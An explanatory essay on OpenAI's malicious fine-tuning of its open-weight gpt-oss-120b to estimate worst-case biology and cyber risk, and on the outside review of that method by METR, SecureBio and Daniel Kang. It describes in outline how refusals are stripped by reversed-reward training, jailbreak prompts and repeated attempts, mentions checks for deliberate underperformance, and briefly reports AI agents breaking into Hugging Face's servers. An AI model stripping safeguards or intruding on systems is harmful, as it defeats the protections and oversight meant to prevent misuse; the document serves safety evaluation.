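# Attacking One's Own Model Before Releasing Its Weights, with Outside Review of the Method

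## Why developers attack their own models before releasing the weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, run and modify. Before the release, it trained a near-final copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and cyberattacks, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. It also asked outsiders to criticise the method: METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with the risks of biotechnology; and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. The case is useful for examining what outside review adds to such a test, which parts outsiders cannot check, and whether such a review could ever become a certificate that other people rely on.

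### What open weights change

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a model as open-weight when its weights are freely available for download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion of these numbers, or parameters, in a file of about 61 gibibytes. The model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes.

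The best-known commercial models are closed. Their weights stay on the company's servers and users reach the models through an app or a programming interface, so the company can screen requests, look for patterns of misuse and shut accounts. Anthropic did so after people used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody has this control over an open-weight model running on a user's own hardware. OpenAI has acknowledged that once the weights are out, it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. A developer therefore has to find out whatever it wants to know about the model's dangers before release.

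Developers still have serious reasons to release weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular platform for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus had blocked the necessary reverse engineering as a possible attack. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have.

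For safety testing, the freedom to modify a model matters most. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data or tasks, and it can cost a tiny fraction of what the original training did. In one harmless example, the American lab Nous Research retrained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to remove political censorship. By the lab's own count, reported in Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*, answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. The retraining took about 52.8 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). According to the lab, this worked because the developer had applied the censorship late and thinly, on top of everything else the model had learned.

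Developers also add refusals late in training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI first filtered hazardous material, especially on biology, out of the training text, and then trained the finished model to refuse unsafe requests. In refusal training by reinforcement learning, the model answers a request, a grader scores the answer, and the training adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. Refusals score well when the request is harmful. Anyone who has the weights can run the same procedure with the scoring reversed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to gpt-oss by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model still answered graduate-level science questions as well as before. A model like this, which answers every request, including harmful ones, is called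 helpful-only. Much less training is often enough to remove safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid protective techniques.

A developer can learn only a limited amount by testing a model in the form in which it will be released. In OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, automated graders found no unsafe answers from gpt-oss-120b to requests about violent wrongdoing. When testers wrapped harmful prompts in known jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round refusals), about 98% or more of the answers stayed safe. These results are reassuring about users who can only type prompts, but they have almost no bearing on users who can retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues called relying on such results the "key flaw" in the safety evidence for earlier open-weight releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's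 Llama 3, whose developers estimated possible harm from how often the models refused.

One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so its score did not measure how much it knew about the subject. After malicious fine-tuning, the same model did better than the experts.

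According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer planning an open release has to consider the whole range of variants that others might make of the model. Prompting the model and reading its outputs can establish only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, so the framework treats adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release.

### Testing the safeguards and testing the capability

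A developer may fine-tune its own model as an attacker would to find out whether the safeguards survive. In that case the tester attacks the refusals or other protections built into the weights and records how much computing power, data and skill it takes to break them. The ability of safeguards to withstand such attacks is usually called tamper-resistance. Besides fine-tuning, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists other attacks, including editing or pruning the weights, compressing them, merging the model with another and steering its internal computations. Current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against this range of attacks.

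The developer may instead assume the safeguards will be removed and test how dangerous the model is without them. The tester first removes the refusals, then turns to elicitation, which means getting the highest possible performance from the model through further training, tools such as a web browser, or repeated attempts at a task. The result is a score on dangerous tasks, or on harmless stand-ins for them.

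A developer who measures only tamper-resistance doesn't learn how much harm a model could do without its safeguards. A weak model may lose its refusals in an afternoon and still be of no use to a would-be poisoner, while a very capable one may resist tampering for weeks and then have disastrous consequences once its safeguards fail.

The gpt-oss experiment tested capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, rates a model's capability High if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices real help in creating known threats. Ordinary tests had already put the default gpt-oss-120b below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model up to that level, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do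 in biology.

Whether a model reaches the High level is a question of absolute risk, the harm the model makes possible in itself, while comparing it with other open models shows its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases because a developer cannot meaningfully intervene after an open release. They also recognized the danger of relying on marginal risk alone. If each new open-weight model only has to be about as dangerous as the last, a series of releases can bring the whole field to the High level without any single increase looking alarming.

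If a fine-tuned model does well on dangerous tasks, the developer knows it can be made capable of them. If it does badly, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have had too little data, the wrong tools or not enough patience. A reassuring result is therefore only as reliable as the attack that produced it. That attack depends on a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what skill, data and computing power they have. OpenAI assumed a technically expert attacker with strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. A different attack budget (the computing power, data, time and number of attempts) might give a different result.

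Some developers now try to reduce dangerous capabilities before release. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported in late 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. A developer that withholds the weights has little need to test what outside attackers could do by fine-tuning, but one that reduces an ability and then publishes the weights still has to find out how much of that ability an attacker could train back in.

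### Three forms of outside assessment

A developer that wants to release its model is not the ideal judge of whether it attacked the model hard enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for bringing in outsiders, and distinguishes three ways of doing so.

In an independent evaluation, outside experts test the model with their own methods. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5. Several organisations received secure access to early versions before launch, and those working on cybersecurity and biosecurity could test them with and without safety mitigations. Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. The tests included METR's measurement of how long a task a model can complete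 and SecureBio's test of practical virology knowledge.

In a methodology review, outsiders assess how the developer tested the model without running the tests themselves. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss. Over several weeks, the reviewers received details of the fine-tuning method and records of the model's attempts at test tasks, and sent back recommendations. The arrangement went slightly beyond a methodology review, since SecureBio also worked with OpenAI to run some of SecureBio's own biology tests on the fine-tuned model.

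In probing by subject experts, people who know a field try the model on problems they choose and judge how useful it is. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model to use on biological scenarios of their own. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

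OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run the worst-case experiments. An outside team with less computing power would probably have mounted a weaker attack and learned little about the worst case. That is a fair reason not to ask METR to repeat the whole training run, but a less convincing reason not to let outsiders examine the model OpenAI had already fine-tuned, since examining it takes far less infrastructure.

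OpenAI's list also leaves out replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's own tests to see whether they get the same numbers. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes both methodology review and replication as ways of confirming a developer's work. It recommends replication particularly for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A methodology review can show that a test measures the wrong thing or leaves out an important skill, but the forum acknowledges that it "cannot catch implementation errors", meaning mistakes that show up only when somebody runs the test, such as a bug in the code.

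### What a certificate is, and why advice is something else

Outside review is easily confused with certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, describes an assessor gathering and reviewing evidence about whether an object, which may be a product, process, design or claim, fulfils stated requirements. If the decision is that the evidence demonstrates this, the assessor issues a statement to that effect, which the standard calls an attestation. Certification is attestation by a third party, a body independent of whoever provides the object and with no interest in using it. When the provider issues the statement itself, the standard calls it a declaration.

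A certificate is a statement by a body independent of the developer that a named object meets published criteria, and others may rely on it. OpenAI's announcement that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability, even after fine-tuning, was a declaration rather than a certificate, because the Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the test results and reached that conclusion, is part of OpenAI.

METR (2025) sent OpenAI 17 recommendations and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI was free to accept some and decline others because they were advice rather than requirements. Nobody outside the company received a statement that the model had passed anything. Good advice can improve a test while there is still time to change it, whereas certification normally comes after the work is finished.

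An assessor from outside the company is not necessarily a third party. Under the ISO/IEC standard, an external body's work still counts as the provider's own if the body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. OpenAI does not make payment depend on results, but it reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. That condition is tolerable for an adviser but would be more awkward for a certifier, whose product is a public statement.

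Certification rules also discourage one body from doing both jobs. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, bars them from consultancy on what they certify. European Accreditation's *Management of CB's impartiality* (2024) explains that consultancy means taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the certified item. How far this would constrain reviewers like METR depends on what the certificate covers. If it covered the model, suggesting a better test would probably not count as helping to design the model, but if it covered the testing procedure, a reviewer whose recommendations had gone into that procedure would be certifying its own work.

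## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI described the experiment in a research paper and a model card, both dated August 5, 2025. For the paper, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned and tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b saved shortly before its training ended. For the model card, OpenAI used the released version. Wallace and colleagues expected the two versions to be about equally capable but warned that the numbers aren't exactly comparable, and a few of the results disagree. The paper leaves out gpt-oss-20b because it was the weaker model. It later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

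OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The team attacked only in biology and cybersecurity. To rate High in self-improvement, a model would have to be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss fell well short of that. Its ordinary training had already included extensive software engineering and research work, so they thought an attacker could add little.

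### The attacker and the training method

The attacker in OpenAI's threat model could not have built gpt-oss from scratch, but can collect specialised data in a harmful field and has a seven-figure computing budget. That budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI put the training run for gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to four to six million dollars at a rental price of two to three dollars an hour. A rival developer's advantage over this attacker therefore probably lies less in money for computing than in data, know-how and the failed runs that come before a good one.

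Such an attacker could make the model more dangerous by removing its refusals, as people had already done with many open-weight models whose "uncensored" versions anyone can download. They could also train it further in a dangerous field. A company that trained gpt-oss to be better at biology or security testing for legitimate reasons, and then published the result, would also have made it more useful to an attacker.

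Wallace and colleagues did both with what they call incremental reinforcement learning. They trained the nearly finished model for some further steps, using the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. This adds skills while largely preserving the model's ability to reason at length before it answers. Published work on stripping safeguards more often uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but the team tried that only briefly, in cybersecurity. They ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting throughout. Because the model had already had extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, they expected gains in specific areas and no dramatic change overall.

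The team first trained the model to stop refusing. They kept a copy from this stage and tested it as well, which makes it possible to tell how much of any improvement came from no longer refusing and how much came from learning something. A single before-and-after score would mix the two effects.

Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the fine-tuned weights. They thought the benefit of being open about the test outweighed the little help an outline gave adversaries.

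### Training for biology

One of the two ideas behind the biology training was web browsing, which had substantially raised scores on biological risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work. The released gpt-oss can already use a browser, and the extra training gave it practice in alternating between reasoning, searching and reading the results.

The team's other idea was to train on specialised data. They combined public question sets in biology and chemistry, in-house sets that included material from Gryphon Scientific (a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work), browsing tasks from the training of OpenAI's Deep Research product, and the data for removing refusals. They also built a synthetic set of laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors for the model to find. Early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at debugging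 protocols, and METR had urged more training data of this kind. A novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of these sets. Wallace and colleagues considered this an advantage, because using such data helps to estimate the most that a novice could gain.

Scores on several biology benchmarks rose substantially during the run, but little of the gain seems to have come from new knowledge. When Wallace and colleagues later explained why the same approach had done so little in cybersecurity, they attributed most of the biology gains to the model no longer refusing requests and having access to a browser.

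### What the biology tests measure

Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins. They measure how well a model handles the steps where someone trying to make a biological weapon would be likely to get stuck, such as working out why an experiment failed. For three of the four main tests, OpenAI compared the models with people who have a doctorate in biology and at least a year of laboratory experience. For the fourth, the long-form questions on creating a biological threat, it gives only an approximate expert score.

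The tacit knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions whose answers are hard to find in writing. To answer them, a person would have to consult the right specialist or have tried the procedure. For the two expert baselines, the 80th-percentile expert scores 63%, and the experts' consensus, meaning their most common answer to each question, scores 80%. The consensus scores higher because individual experts make different mistakes, and voting cancels out many of them.

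In the long-form test, another AI model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. OpenAI checked the grader's judgements against a biosecurity expert's. The long-form test is the only one of the four that the released gpt-oss refused to a substantial degree.

Each of ProtocolQA's 108 questions presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the resulting failure and asks how to fix it. OpenAI converted the original multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, which are harder, and had 19 scientists take the test. Their median score was 42%. Wallace and colleagues call the higher baseline, 54%, the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the consensus. No model reached even the median, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the result.

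TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced with this experiment, has the same purpose but uses protocols that can't be found online, which reduces the risk that the answers were in a model's training text. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used, then devised errors of the kind people make in the lab. The benchmark has 52 protocols with three questions each, but the comparison with human experts uses only one question per protocol. Twelve experts took that version, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%. With 52 questions, one answer changes the score by almost two points, so small differences between models mean little.

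In the model card, OpenAI also reported a virology test of 350 questions from SecureBio, some with images. Every model beat the average human score of 40%, and o3 scored highest. Since gpt-oss reads only text, Wallace and colleagues used a newer text-only version of the test. On average across SecureBio's own set of tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3.

### How the fine-tuned model compared

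OpenAI used o3, one of its closed models, as a reference point because it had already judged o3 to be below High capability. A version of o3 without refusals also approximated what an attacker might get out of a closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts.

The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The team ran them without a browser or malicious fine-tuning, and used jailbreak prompts and repeated sampling to get past their refusals. To see what a browser might add to an open model, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

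The table gives the results for gpt-oss after the full biology training.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the consensus (80%) | One point ahead in the paper, behind in the model card | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Long-form threat questions | Above the approximate baseline (20%) | Behind | Within noise of all three |
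| ProtocolQA | Below the median (42%) | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) | Behind | Significantly ahead of all three |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering biology questions but poor at working out what had gone wrong in an experiment, even after training on data made for that purpose. ProtocolQA is therefore an important test. METR pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If fine-tuning had lifted gpt-oss above that baseline, it would have been much harder to argue that the model was safely below High.

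gpt-oss outperforms other open models most clearly on TroubleshootingBench, and it did so before any malicious fine-tuning. It is more likely than they are to diagnose a failed experiment correctly, though all the models scored below the expert threshold. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

OpenAI also tried using more computing power on each question. Several copies of the model answered the same tacit knowledge question independently, and the most common answer counted. This did not raise the score. Voting helps human experts a great deal on the same test, so the copies were probably making the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

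Another experiment tested whether limiting the model's exposure to biology had made any difference. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on only about half as much of several biology-related datasets as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. The team removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way and expected it to outperform gpt-oss in biology, but the two models performed about the same. Wallace and colleagues concluded that using less biology data had brought no easy safety gains, and suggested that an attacker might get no quick gains from putting the missing data back. The second inference is weaker, because the experiment compared two finished models that may differ in many other ways, and nobody trained gpt-oss on the missing text.

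### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues were less worried about novices and expected most of the catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to automate work that now limits the scale of their operations. A model that only helps with coding wouldn't be enough for that.

The team trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. The challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned level. Their topics included cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a program does by taking it apart), forensics and attacks on web applications. The team held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. It used a separate public set called Cybench to decide when to stop training, a common precaution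 against a model that improves only on its training problems.

The model worked in an isolated computing environment with standard security tools and a web browser. The browser could have let it cheat, because participants in these competitions often publish their solutions. The team had o3 compile a list of sites with solutions and blocked them, along with most pages that contained a challenge's name or its flag. They saw no sign of cheating.

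OpenAI scores these challenges by whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. Fine-tuning raised this score slightly on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model finished three percentage points below o3 in the model card.

The other test used five small emulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which the model has to find several weaknesses and exploit them in the right order to reach a goal. Without hints, every model scored zero, including o3. OpenAI's accounts differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but according to the model card, no model solved any exercise even with hints.

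A test on which every model scores zero can't show whether the training helped. Wallace and colleagues instead take a low score on these exercises as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack by itself, though they wouldn't take a high score as proof of High capability. That seems reasonable, but they had no expert baseline and only assumed that a security professional could solve all the network exercises and most of the competition challenges.

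Losing its refusals and using a browser had helped the model in biology, but neither did much in cybersecurity, where fine-tuning brought only a small gain. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use the browser 74% of the time, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with security skills in particular. The model managed its time badly, let slow commands run on, made errors with its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too early. Its ordinary training had already included a lot of practice at long tasks, and a few hundred extra puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

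### More attempts and other methods

Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. They trained it to imitate successful solutions by an internal predecessor of o3, and in one variant had gpt-oss reword those solutions first so that it would learn from text closer to its own. They also let the model generate several possible next steps at each point and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

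Repetition is a simpler approach. An attacker who can try again and again may need only one success, so the team estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve most of the professional challenges. They fitted a curve of this form to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts to resemble each other. Attempts are independent when α is 1, and each retry helps less than the one before when α is lower. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would reach a pass@k of 75% after about 27 tries if α were 1, but would need about 730 if α were 0.5.

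For gpt-oss, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts, which the paper's main text and appendix both tie to solving 75% of the professional challenges. A figure caption instead mentions "50% professional human level performance" and gives only a rough number of attempts, in the hundreds. The 75% target is the one that matches 367, since the appendix contains the calculation. The caption also fits poorly with the team's formula, under which reaching 50% takes at most half as many attempts as reaching 75%, or about 184, as long as retries are no better than independent chances. It is also unclear where a professional human level of 50% comes from, since the team had no human baseline.

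Either figure is a rough extrapolation. OpenAI normally runs 16 attempts per challenge, and if the curve is based on those, 367 is more than 20 times as many as the data covers. Wallace and colleagues themselves call the estimate naive. They reasonably point out that a well-funded group could afford hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but that this is much less attractive against a live system, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

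### Below High, and little added risk

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b below High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately do not make the first judgement themselves, which they treat as a broader decision that also considers threat models and available safeguards. They contribute a comparison to that decision. OpenAI had found o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was on the whole weaker than o3, so it should be below High as well.

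This is a good argument if o3 was clearly below the High threshold. OpenAI considered it far below the threshold in cybersecurity, but the margin was smaller in biology. METR described o3 as close to the threshold, and OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology when gpt-oss came out. Since OpenAI hasn't published its exact criteria, outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold o3 was.

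A researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought the biology results left open whether gpt-oss should count as High. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, a commentary posted online after the release (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the researcher put the chance that it would in retrospect count as High at perhaps 25%. The estimate for o3, which OpenAI had used as its reference for a model below High, was 35%. The researcher accepted that the tests showed gpt-oss to be little better than other open models, and tentatively supported the release. A commenter with laboratory experience added that such benchmarks miss much of what makes the work difficult, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample.

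The evidence for the second part, on marginal risk, is stronger, but it depends on which versions of the models are compared. In the model card's introduction, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with existing open models in their ordinary form and found that at least one of them nearly matched it on most tests. Another version of the card makes the comparison with gpt-oss-120b without specifying the fine-tuned version. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the other models as released and without a browser, and again found another model at or near its score on most tests. The comparison using the fine-tuned version is more demanding because it gives gpt-oss an advantage the other models did not have.

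The answer also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI then cited both as evidence that gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier much. If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, the same model would have carried a somewhat larger marginal risk.

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the 2026 ICLR version, they wrote that the results had led them to believe that the "net new harm" from releasing it was limited. Other researchers can dispute this claim about harm, whereas the earlier wording reported what had gone into a decision within OpenAI.

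### What the authors doubted

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a stronger attack may have been possible. Their datasets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The cybersecurity set, for instance, had many cryptography puzzles but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Their tools were also basic. Other researchers have had better results from systems that split a task among several agents and track progress, and specialised software or a combination of different models might also have helped.

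The third reason is that many dangerous abilities depend more on what a model knows than on how well it reasons, and reinforcement learning mostly affects reasoning. An attacker could instead continue the earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text, and include the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues say that this might produce further gains. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier suggestion that restoring the missing biology material would bring no quick gains, and only an experiment could show which is closer to the truth.

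Wallace and colleagues' first doubt about marginal risk concerns the rival models. The team did not have the capacity to fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking in the same way, so it compared the worst version of gpt-oss it could make with more or less ordinary versions of the others. This understates what the rivals could do in an attacker's hands and mostly makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so Wallace and colleagues infer that a rival that beats it under these conditions really is more capable. However, the experiment did not measure how dangerous the rivals could become. Nobody ran the equivalent tests on them, which would have been needed to establish the absolute level of risk among open-weight models in August 2025.

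Scores may also miss things that matter to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to fine-tune and run, and how often it makes things up. Two models with the same ProtocolQA score are not equally useful if one runs on a single processor and the other needs a rack of them, or if one gives plausible but wrong instructions far more often. gpt-oss may be more useful than its scores suggest because OpenAI designed it to run on modest hardware. But its error rate may make it less useful, since gpt-oss-120b without a browser gave wrong answers 78% of the time in OpenAI's test of short factual questions.

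Some of the tests also have margins of error several percentage points wide. This random variation matters most when small gains add up over successive releases. On ProtocolQA, the median expert and the higher baseline are 12 points apart. Six releases that each added two points would cover that distance, but a developer that compared each model only with the previous one might not be able to show that any single gain was real.

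Wallace and colleagues didn't expect their reassuring result to hold for long. They wrote that if capabilities kept improving at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High, and developers couldn't then rely on their models being too weak to be dangerous. They pointed to methods to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and to broader investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

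## What METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed, and what changed

OpenAI asked for outside criticism before it attacked gpt-oss-120b, while it could still change the training data and the tests. Besides METR, it chose SecureBio for biology and Daniel Kang for cybersecurity, the two fields it was testing. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio, write in *2025 in Review* (2026) that all the leading developers have cited its biology tests in model cards or risk frameworks, and that several license them. Kang had co-written one of the papers that Wallace and colleagues cite as evidence that systems with several agents get better results.

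In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, the Redwood researcher who doubted OpenAI's biology results called the selection of experts reasonable and saw no sign of cherry-picking.

### How the review worked

The reviewers began with OpenAI's earlier trial of malicious fine-tuning on a different model, the closed o4-mini. According to METR, OpenAI sent them an early draft of the paper with preliminary o4-mini results, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini attempting the tests. OpenAI also gave them unpublished details of its scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts.

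The reviewers then had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors and sent in written recommendations. OpenAI had required that each recommendation concern stronger elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR's recommendations went to the researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group, which later judged the results.

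After that, OpenAI ran the fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b and told the reviewers which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the others. METR read the published paper and independently assessed how OpenAI had handled its advice.

This order let the reviewers improve the attack before OpenAI ran it on the model it meant to release, whereas comments on a finished experiment usually lead to little more than extra caveats. But they gave their advice after seeing transcripts from a different model, o4-mini, which would not have shown any weakness in the method that appeared only with gpt-oss.

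### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and classified them as follows.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented | Marked urgent | Urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
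| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, one more than METR does. The difference is probably due to an urgent item in the last category, in which METR asked OpenAI to set clear criteria for rating a model High and to justify both those criteria and its use of ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to fix a faulty laboratory protocol. OpenAI lists this item as done because it clarified its criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. It explained that the rating comes from a holistic judgement and that ProtocolQA measures the ability to detect errors, which its other tests don't measure.

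METR gave OpenAI credit for the explanation of ProtocolQA, but marked the item as partially addressed rather than implemented because OpenAI still hadn't said which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. METR's reading seems the better one, because a developer that says it uses holistic judgement has described how it decides without giving outsiders a way to predict or check a decision.

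The number of urgent items is harder to reconcile. METR marked six of its recommendations as urgent, and SecureBio and Kang made only five between them, so the total can't exceed 11, yet OpenAI gives 12. The figures fit if OpenAI counted seven of METR's recommendations and all five of the others as urgent. In that case, it adopted all seven from METR and two of the other five, and refused the remaining three. This split is only inferred from the totals, because OpenAI doesn't say which reviewer made which recommendation.

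METR's table also shows that OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven recommendations for making the attack stronger, but only two of the six for adding tests. New tests take time to write and need human experts for comparison, so the 14-day limit probably made them harder to add.

### Changes that could have affected the result

Some changes only clarified the paper, such as a description of who the human experts were and how OpenAI calculated their scores. Others could have altered OpenAI's findings, especially those involving ProtocolQA. METR made several recommendations about this test, the only one of OpenAI's earlier biology tests on which o3 had stayed below the expert baseline.

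METR asked for training data more like ProtocolQA, so OpenAI had o3 insert deliberate errors into protocols and trained the model on them. This change had the best chance of overturning the result. The model still fell short, and because it had now been trained for this skill, the low score is better evidence of a real weakness. The evidence isn't conclusive, because o3 itself scores below the human experts on ProtocolQA, so the training set contained only the kinds of mistake that a model with the same weakness could produce.

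In its summary of this change, OpenAI wrote that it tested such datasets "to confirm no harmful uplift". This wording is a little odd, because the purpose was to look for uplift as hard as possible, and a team that expects to find none may stop too early.

METR also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. It also reran o3 with a list of blocked websites. OpenAI's argument depended on gpt-oss being weaker than o3, and if o3 had been able to look up protocols that the other models couldn't reach, some of its lead would have come from access to the answers. After the corrections, o3 still had the highest score.

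OpenAI lists TroubleshootingBench as another response to the request for checks. Scientists submitted more than 100 protocols for it, and other experts then took the finished test. That is a lot of work for 14 business days, so OpenAI may have started before the review.

The new test affected both of OpenAI's conclusions. o3 also falls below the expert baseline on it, so the claim that models at this level are poor at troubleshooting no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone. But the test also added evidence that the release might add some new biological capability, because gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the other open-weight models on it.

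OpenAI also replaced an outdated virology test with the current version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, using the 101 of its 322 questions that don't require images. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the test's release, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. The update made the comparison between gpt-oss and o3 fairer, since image questions would have lowered gpt-oss's score for reasons unrelated to virology. It probably couldn't have changed the decision about the High rating, because OpenAI had rated o3 below High even though o3 was already well ahead of the experts in virology.

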